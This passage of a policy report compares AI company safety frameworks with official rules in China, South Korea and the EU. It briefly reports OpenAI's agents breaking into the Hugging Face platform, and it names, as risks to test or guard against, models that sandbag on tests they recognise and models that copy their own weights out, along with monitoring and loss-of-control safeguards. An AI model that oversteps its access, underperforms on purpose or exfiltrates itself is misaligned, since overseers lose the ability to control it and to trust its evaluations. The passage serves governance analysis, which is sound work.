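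OpenAI classifies a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can use tools to find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The definition puts no number on "many", so OpenAI has to judge how many systems are enough.

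OpenAI also chooses the tests, grades them, and decides how much uncertainty to accept. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. In this case, OpenAI used its discretion cautiously and acted before it was certain.

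OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in 2025, so it could end the halt by writing one.

OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and allowed others to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training already met the new requirements, but a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

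OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, as the company's first model rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had strengthened its protections and planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, which the framework leaves OpenAI to decide.

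OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Stelling and colleagues note that leadership may decide without the advisory group and that the board may reverse its decision. They also point to a clause on "marginal risk", which lets OpenAI consider competitors' practices when judging whether its safeguards are adequate.

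Even with this much discretion, the threshold led to resource-intensive measures. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools, and it estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. But OpenAI also attributes the pauses to its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face that July, so the threshold alone does not explain them.

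### SaferAI's assessment

SaferAI, a French non-profit, published the most detailed comparison of the frameworks in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. Stelling and colleagues drew on practices from aviation, nuclear power, finance and other high-risk industries to write 65 weighted criteria in four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. They scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

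| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
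| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row is the most useful for a regulator. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. In governance, the combined score is 75 percent against a median of 20, which suggests that most companies have not copied arrangements that already exist, such as a named risk officer or a board committee on risk. In risk analysis, even the combined score is only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has invented the methods yet. The 54 percent is probably somewhat too high, since taking the highest of twelve subjective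 scores favors those the researchers overrated.

Risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, was one of the three subjects on which companies scored worst. Every company scored below 25 percent on it, and none stated its tolerance as a probability of a given harm. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, sets its misuse limit at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage but does not say what likelihood of such an event would be too high. Safeguards are just as hard to measure, because no company committed to a figure such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

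The companies scored even lower on having a way to find dangers not already on their lists. Nine of the twelve scored zero, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework included a dedicated effort to spot new kinds of risk, but the 2025 version contains no such commitment.

The median score for safeguards against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model, was 6 percent. Companies mostly described their ongoing research. Google DeepMind sets no level of acceptable risk for loss of control because it regards its thresholds as exploratory. That is more honest than inventing a number, but outsiders cannot tell what would make the company stop.

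### Commitments that got weaker

Stelling and colleagues found that two companies weakened their frameworks during the study. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in August it wrote only that it "may" do so. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version of its framework, published in August, removed the specific capability thresholds in the February draft, which Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded on cybersecurity tests.

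Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The company replaced that threshold with one based on "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and added a provision for weighing its risks against those of competitors.

Stelling and colleagues write that neither company clearly justified its changes, but acknowledge that practice inside the companies may not have changed. Both companies had promised at Seoul to explain such changes publicly, so they broke that commitment even if the new wording is better.

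METR's *Published company policies* traces Anthropic's safety policy from the first version in September 2023 to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The biggest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 removed the company's promise to pause on its own if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic (2026) published its reasoning along with the new text. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

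### How much the scores can show

SaferAI scored companies' public frameworks rather than their conduct, so a company with strict internal rules and a short public framework does badly, while one with an impressive framework that nobody follows does well. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, regardless of whether it is set too high to catch anything. They come from industries that learned from decades of accidents, so low scores were to be expected from frameworks that were at most two or three years old. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

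The ranking also depends on what counts as evidence. Meta scores 21 percent here and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers research and published test results, gives Google DeepMind the same 20 percent but Meta only 5.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted the same twelve frameworks in their November update of the *International AI Safety Report*. They also found that companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and for linking that risk to what a model can do. They are less concerned about the variety among frameworks, which they say may show over time which approaches work best. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Malcolm Murray of SaferAI worked on both.

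The update also includes evidence of what companies did, which SaferAI's method leaves out. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies reported this themselves, but their accounts describe an if-then rule working roughly as intended.

### Which promises companies kept

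Wang and colleagues similarly assessed companies against the White House commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from sixteen companies up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. Two scorers working separately agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 judgements, and the researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

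The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92 percent, but half of them passed partly because they made no such products. The eight that did make them still averaged 84 percent. The companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

Model-weight security had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits their results, in which eleven companies scored zero and no company met more than two of the three indicators. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, they did not promise to publish proof. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no evidence that the company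 kept its commitment, which does not show that the company broke it.

Companies that signed the White House commitments in July scored 69 percent on average, and those that signed in September scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, the White House had largely written down what the leading companies were already doing, and the scores are weak evidence of whether signing changed anything.

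Promises to do something specific are easier to judge. At the British summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Shared structure, different contents

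By 2025 the companies with frameworks had settled on broadly similar ways to organise the problem, partly by reading each other's work. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew on Meta's framework in setting its criteria for choosing risks. METR, which helped start the practice, publishes example frameworks for companies to adapt.

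The frameworks differ on points where a regulator would want a number or a rule. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test its models every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, while seven of the twelve companies committed to no regular schedule. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out the risk of models acting or copying themselves on their own because it considers the research immature. Some of this variation makes sense, since companies with less advanced models have less reason to plan for the most extreme capabilities.

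Officials in Britain and Seoul adopted the structure the frameworks shared and let the companies set the numbers. The EU code and Californian law that now refer to frameworks do much the same. In 2025, regulators had no agreed figure for severe harm to copy. xAI's figure was a hundred deaths and OpenAI's was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and neither company had said how likely such a disaster would have to be before it stopped.

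## China and South Korea: official technical detail for new AI rules, 2023 to 2026

China set official pass marks for chatbots almost three months before the May 2024 Seoul summit, where governments let companies choose their own risk thresholds. South Korea, which co-hosted the summit with Britain, later wrote detailed guidance for an AI law that took effect in January 2026. In both countries a public body supplied the operational detail, so both cases show how far officials can get without copying company frameworks.

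China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are binding rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator from anyone offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, but it does not describe the assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, describes it in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, calls the document a supporting document for the Interim Measures. A national standard followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

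| Step | Date | Days after the duties began |
|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures take effect | 15 August 2023 | 0 |
| Final technical document | 29 February 2024 | 198 |
| Draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | 276 |
| National standard issued | 25 April 2025 | 619 |
| National standard takes effect | 1 November 2025 | 809 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, decree and safety guidelines | 22 January 2026 | 0 |
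| South Korea: earliest end of the period without fines | January 2027 | about 365 |

Chinese providers therefore spent 198 days under a binding duty without a final official method. They had some guidance from a draft that TC260 published in October 2023, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The 421 days between the technical document and the national standard mattered less, because the technical document already worked as interim guidance. The committee quickly began turning it into a standard, with a draft dated 78 days after the technical document, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies.

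### How a Chinese provider tests a chatbot

Under the 2024 document, a company preparing its filing works through these steps:

1. It samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and checks again afterwards. It must reject a source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. It checks at least 4,000 random items of training data by hand, and 96 percent must be clean. It also checks at least a tenth of all the data with keywords and classifiers (models that sort content into categories), and 98 percent must be clean.
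3. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and updates it monthly. It puts at least 1,000 of these to the model, and 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Staff judge one sample by hand, and the company checks two more with keywords and a classifier.
4. It builds two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, and draws at least 300 from each. With 300 questions, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first bank and at most 15 from the second.
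5. It marks every provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". If it did the assessment itself, the legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legality all sign the report.

The fourth step limits refusals, which stops a company from passing by making its model decline every awkward question. The questions the model must answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age and health.

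TC260 worded the pass rates as requirements but the sizes of the question banks as recommendations, which do not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard keeps the 5 percent and 90 percent limits in its main text and moves the question banks and refusal rates to an annex "for reference". The standard itself is formally only recommended. But a company that needs to complete a filing has little to gain from treating the recommendations as optional, just as the drug makers Parrillo heard about followed even draft guidance from the FDA.

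The 2024 document also allows a company that uses a different method to explain it and prove that it has the same effect, and one that falls short to describe its plan for catching up. The company's report then concludes that it "partially" meets the requirements. TC260 does not state what the regulator should do with such a report.

A company can find out whether it has passed with a few weeks of work, but the 90 percent pass mark applies to all the answers together. TC260 recommends at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks, which cover political content and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. That accounts for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions and leaves the company to choose the rest. A model that failed all 50 questions on one risk and passed all the others would score about 97.5 percent. An average may be good enough for insulting remarks about someone's home region,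 but not for instructions that could kill thousands of people.

### Companies on the drafting group

Companies took part in the official drafting. The 2024 document names 35 drafting organisations, including 17 companies, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu. The 2025 standard names 41, including 23 companies, among them DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI. The others are mostly universities, state laboratories and government bodies, such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The lists do not show who proposed which number, so it is impossible to tell whether the 90 percent figure came from an official or from a company that already met it.

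Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI never published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, but they helped write these official documents, which set numerical pass marks. Companies may find it easier to accept a number that binds their rivals too. The pass marks also concern a different kind of harm than the Seoul frameworks were meant to address.

### What the Chinese tests leave out

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Officials could produce this list quickly because they already had most of it. TC260 took its definition of illegal and unhealthy information from existing rules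 on online content, which list eleven illegal types and nine unhealthy ones. This fits the earlier American finding that regulators catch up best when a new technology causes a familiar harm.

The 2024 document mentions severe capabilities once, in its general provisions. There, TC260 advises providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to "focus on" the risk that someone uses AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no question bank or pass rate to these risks. For them, the capability-to-guidance interval therefore has a start and a first mention (February 2024), but no first usable instruction. The 2025 standard has no such passage among its requirements. TC260 may have dropped it because the annex has assessors mark each item as compliant or not, which they can't do for an instruction to pay attention.

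The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, does discuss weapons and loss of human control, but it describes risks and countermeasures in general terms and sets no pass-or-fail test for models.

Adding such questions to the banks would not solve the problem, because the refusal test measures how a chatbot responds to direct questions. A model could refuse all 300 questions and still reach a capability threshold like OpenAI's for cybersecurity, which concerns what the model could do for a person who gets past its refusals or steals its weights.

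It is also unclear how well companies follow the content rules. CSET, which translated both Chinese documents, questions how enforceable the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China's AI industry.

### South Korea's guidance on the first day

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, sets separate duties on transparency, the safety of the most capable models, and "high-impact" AI in sensitive areas such as lending and hiring. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the public had little detail for more than a year on the scope of these duties or which companies they covered.

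The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) then filled in the detail through a decree, public notices and five guidelines. It released draft guidelines in September 2025 and finalised them after about four months of feedback, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. The comment period set out in MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* ended on 22 December. Two days later, Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted and had rejected calls to suspend the duties. The safety guidelines came out on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The duty-to-guidance interval was zero, and companies had already had the drafts for months.

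According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft notice on safety sets the threshold for the most capable models at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk, and adds further risk-based criteria. A company whose model meets these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, manage incidents, and submit the results. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case it must meet both sets of requirements.

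The test for high-impact AI is qualitative. A system must fall within a listed area and be capable of a "significant effect" on people's safety or basic rights.

### A year without fines

The ministry promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. The US International Trade Administration says it is also postponing fact-finding investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). According to the Korean law firm BKL, companies can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, or disobeying a corrective order. A company that neglected its safety duties would therefore probably be fined only if it also disobeyed a corrective order.

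The Korean government presents the grace period as help for companies. A more hostile IAPP article describes it as a way to neutralise the law, and quotes the ministry's description of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Shim Jae-min (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reported that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, praised Korea's guidance-based first year as a reference for other countries. AWS sells AI services in Korea, so it has an interest in light enforcement, but so many companies were unready that immediate fines would have achieved little.

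Korea may lose more by giving up investigations than by giving up such small fines, because it has put off much of its chance to find out what companies are doing while its guidance is still new. American car regulators learned most from ordering companies to report crashes. The ministry's main substitute for investigations is a help desk for companies.

By late September the desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*). The transparency guidelines are quite specific. A company may label AI-made content with a visible mark or a hidden machine-readable one, but with a hidden mark it must also tell users at least once, in text or speech. Some companies complained that this requirement makes hidden marks nearly useless. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, objected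 that people can read "significant effect" differently, and wants the criteria in binding law. Enquiries are an imperfect sign of confusion, since a company that asks is at least trying to comply.

Firms also disagree about AI that they use only in-house. In October the Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 changes to the Act and complained that in-house systems face the same rules as services for customers, as Park Dong-hae (2026) reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*. In November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the leading law firm BKL, warned that a bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so falls outside the Act. Applicants might then never learn that a machine had assessed them. Kang said the Act should rule out this reading, but did not claim that it was correct, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*. This uncertainty about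 whether the Act covers in-house AI is a bad sign after ten months of guidance.

Few start-ups were ready at the start. In a survey of 101 start-ups released in January 2026, 2 percent said that they had a plan and were preparing. The final guidelines were only just appearing then, so the figure reflects how few companies had acted on drafts, not what the guidelines later achieved. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for a longer period without fines. *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"* (Kim Si-so, 2026) reports the group's argument that the transparency criteria were still unclear and that the notice on the duties of high-impact operators was not final. Employers' groups usually want more time, but if this one is right about the notice, part of Korea's official detail was more than ten months late.

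*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) summarises nine bills to amend the Act that legislators introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current law has no separate safety regime for such models, although the Act already puts safety duties on models above the compute threshold. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. None of the nine had passed by early August.

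### What is easy to count

China's numerical thresholds are rules in Kaplow's sense, so companies do not have to ask the kind of question that the Korean help desk often receives. A Chinese provider may dislike the 90 percent threshold but can understand it without a lawyer.

Officials can put numbers on only some things, though, and they tend to regulate those more firmly. China's 2025 standard requires at least 90 percent of a model's answers to be free of the listed risks, but for accuracy the assessor only checks that the company has "technical measures" to improve it. Accuracy probably matters more to a patient asking about a drug than most of the 31 risks do. Korea's compute threshold has a similar weakness. A company can easily add up its compute and see whether the safety notice applies, but two models with the same total can differ greatly in what they can do. The extra risk criteria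 should help with models above the threshold that pose little danger, but they don't address dangerous models below it.

The Chinese case shows that officials can write tests within months, without waiting for companies to publish frameworks, when they already know which outputs they want to prevent. They had no comparable list of outputs for severe capabilities, and issued a warning instead of a test. In Korea, companies are starting to fill gaps in the official guidance themselves. Kang reported that some are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but may not count as high-impact under the Act.

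## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

Public bodies in China and South Korea wrote the operational detail of their countries' AI rules. The European Union gave most of that work to independent experts, who produced a voluntary code. Two articles of the AI Act set out the binding duties behind the code.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect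 the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission alone enforces both articles. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the provider to recall a model.

Neither article sets out a method, and the EU's standards bodies, which usually supply such detail, can take years to do so. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a brief from the think tank Interface, explains that Article 56 called for a code to bridge that gap. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the code as a temporary tool that companies can use until harmonised standards exist.

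| Event | Date | Days from the start of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Legal deadline for the code | 2 May 2025 | −92 |
| Experts publish the code | 10 July 2025 | −23 |
| Commission publishes guidelines on who is covered | 18 July 2025 | −15 |
| Commission and AI Board endorse the code | 1 August 2025 | −1 |
| Duties begin for new models | 2 August 2025 | 0 |
| Commission gains power to fine | 2 August 2026 | +365 |
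| Commission publishes a report on how to read one part of the code | 28 October 2026 | +452 |
| Duties begin to bite for models already on the market | 2 August 2027 | +730 |

The experts finished the code 69 days after the legal deadline and 23 days before the rules took effect. Following a code only helps a company if the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, find it adequate. They did so on 1 August, according to *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, so companies had one day's notice that following the code would count. The delay was probably manageable because companies faced no fines for the first year. But a company that was training a model with systemic risk on 2 August had only two weeks to notify the Commission.

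### Who has to comply

The code describes what providers should do, and the guidelines of 18 July explain who counts as a provider. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The test is only indicative. A model that transcribes speech or plays chess is not general-purpose even if its training used ten times as much compute, because it can do only one thing well. The Commission raised the figure after its public consultation because it decided that the small models among its reference examples, which universities and research non-profits had built, were unrepresentative.

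The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 operations. Soder and Prović note that the code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies, while about 33 models had passed the threshold by July 2025. They call this a notable discrepancy, but one company may have several models. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model that falls below it.

Companies that adapt someone else's model had more reason to wait for the guidelines. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, such a company becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly, and the Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and the original model poses systemic risk, it can use a third of 10^25 operations instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Few companies use that much compute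 to adapt a model.

The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do and says it may change its approach. The largest developers knew without the guidelines that the Act covered them, but smaller developers did not find out until 15 days before their duties began.

### Independent chairs and a thousand participants

The Commission appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups to write the code. One group handled transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the assessment of systemic risk, technical safeguards and company governance. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the chairs of the safety groups describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. According to the European Commission's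 *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 others took part, including companies, campaign groups, academics and governments.

The chairs published three drafts before the final text and took comments on each. They worked fast, and this affected the quality of the drafts. The chairs admitted in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which was open to participants' comments until 15 January 2025, that they had spent their time refining individual commitments and had not made sure that all the parts fitted together.

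Model developers had an additional way to comment on the Code. The chairs explain in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they would gather comments through a survey, the working groups and separate "provider workshops". Campaign groups complained that the workshops gave developers privileged access to the people writing the text. The Commission and the chairs point to the chairs' independence and the number of participants. Both are real safeguards, but they don't resolve the complaint, because someone in a small meeting with the chairs has more influence than someone who submits one of hundreds of survey responses.

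The workshops still had a sensible purpose, because the chairs had to find out what was feasible and only the developers had run tests of this kind on the most capable models. This is Dickinson's point about who holds the relevant knowledge. Soder and Prović consider the process more open than ordinary standard-setting, where participation fees can keep smaller organisations out, but they warn that consultation on this scale can become tokenism. The changes between drafts are better evidence of who had influence than the attendance figures.

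### What changed between the drafts

Outside evaluation was among the measures that industry fought hardest. In early 2025 its lobbyists objected to the expectation that companies would give outside evaluators enough time, engineering help, computing budgets and largely unrestricted access to models. They wanted the code to accept looser arrangements after a model's release, such as research by outsiders and bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws.

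The chairs kept outside evaluation before release but softened the terms. Evaluators must get "adequate" access, which includes, "as appropriate", the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. Lobbyists had proposed bug bounties and outside research as an alternative to evaluation before release, but the code includes them as examples of monitoring after release, in addition to the earlier evaluation. Companies must also give some independent evaluators free access after release, may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules, and normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

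The code's main weakness is its exception for models about as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". Any model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company understands it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model may therefore never have gone through the code's assessment. The exception matters little for a company's most capable new model, which should outscore anything from early 2025, but it could cover many smaller models.

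The list of risks changed more visibly. The first draft, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final text drops automated AI research and discrimination, leaving four. It still mentions automated research as a capability that can cause other risks and as part of the definition of loss of control, but it mentions discrimination only in a longer list of examples.

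That change followed a dispute over what systemic risk means. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a split between participants who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention for harms to fundamental rights, which may already be happening and may affect many vulnerable people. The second group lost most of the argument, as the four named risks barely touch on fundamental rights, except under manipulation.

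The code requires signatories to identify risks in two ways. Every signatory must examine four risks that the code names. It must also compile its own list from five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic for its model. The examples it must draw on include risks to privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. The company therefore decides whether discrimination by its model counts as a systemic risk, and a company that would rather not assess it can argue that it doesn't.

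The four remaining risks are also the ones that company frameworks were most likely to cover already. This is some evidence that company drafts became the official standard, but the chairs also had to consider international approaches, and they may have learned from the same researchers as the companies.

Whistleblower protection also became weaker during drafting. Soder and Prović report that earlier drafts had provisions on it and that the final text only refers to the existing EU directive, which would probably not protect employees in the United States. Their account is slightly too harsh, because the final text also lists a policy of not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities, though only as an example of what a healthy risk culture might look like.

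IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) quotes the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, as saying that the final code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

### The safety chapter, from framework to incident report

A signatory with a new model must first approve its safety framework, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

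The framework centers on the if-then pairing of capabilities and safeguards that companies already used. Signatories must also estimate when they will reach the next tier and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence their decisions. They must review the framework, and any failures to follow it, at least every twelve months after release. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. A signatory that weakened its framework without clear reasons, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025, would now break the code.

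After the company identifies its risks by the two routes above, it writes and analyses scenarios of how each could cause harm. It searches the literature, past incidents and forecasts, then tests the model. Unlike the Chinese question banks, these tests have to show what a determined person could do with the model. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, which may mean retraining the model or giving it tools. They must also guard against a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

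The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The chairs let companies give this estimate in almost any form, including a single word such as "moderate". The requirement may therefore add less than it seems to, even though companies had not stated their risk tolerance as a probability before.

If the company judges the risk unacceptable, it may not develop, release or use the model until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk. Company frameworks had similar rules. The code adds that the company must act early if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

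The rules for safeguards are uneven. To prevent misuse, companies choose from examples such as filtering training data, monitoring what goes in and out, and releasing the model to vetted users first. The rules on stopping theft are far more exact:

- Security must hold at least against a group of about ten professional hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company.
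- It must also hold against insiders, and the definition includes AI models that try to copy themselves out.
- Companies must keep a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights and review at least every six months who can reach them.
- Weights in transit or storage need encryption of at least 256 bits.

A company that departs from a listed measure must meet the same objective another way. Computer security methods had been tested over decades, but nobody had an equally tested method for stopping a model from helping to build a weapon. A model is fully exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

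All of this goes into a model report, which the AI Office must have by the day of release. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. In the report, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It includes every test result relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can check whether the company interpreted the results fairly. It also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

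The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of the framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. Outsiders can therefore compare companies using little more than what those companies chose to publish before the code.

The last stage is incident reporting. The reporting period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in an incident.

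| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company updates the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then files a final report within 60 days. It does not have to report near misses separately, but may have to revise its model report after one. These reporting rules are the clearest in the chapter and differ most from what companies had promised at Seoul. Like the American crash-reporting order, they do not require a particular testing method.

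The code therefore follows the companies on how to judge risk but goes beyond them on what they must tell the regulator and when. Other parts of the code became vaguer as it neared completion. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the final text had "stripped back" the detail on what a framework should contain, and suggested that the Commission might be hoping companies would reach a consensus on this themselves.

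Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done. The overlap they found makes it harder to credit the code with those existing practices, so its effect should show up mainly in the measures it added.

### What a signature is worth

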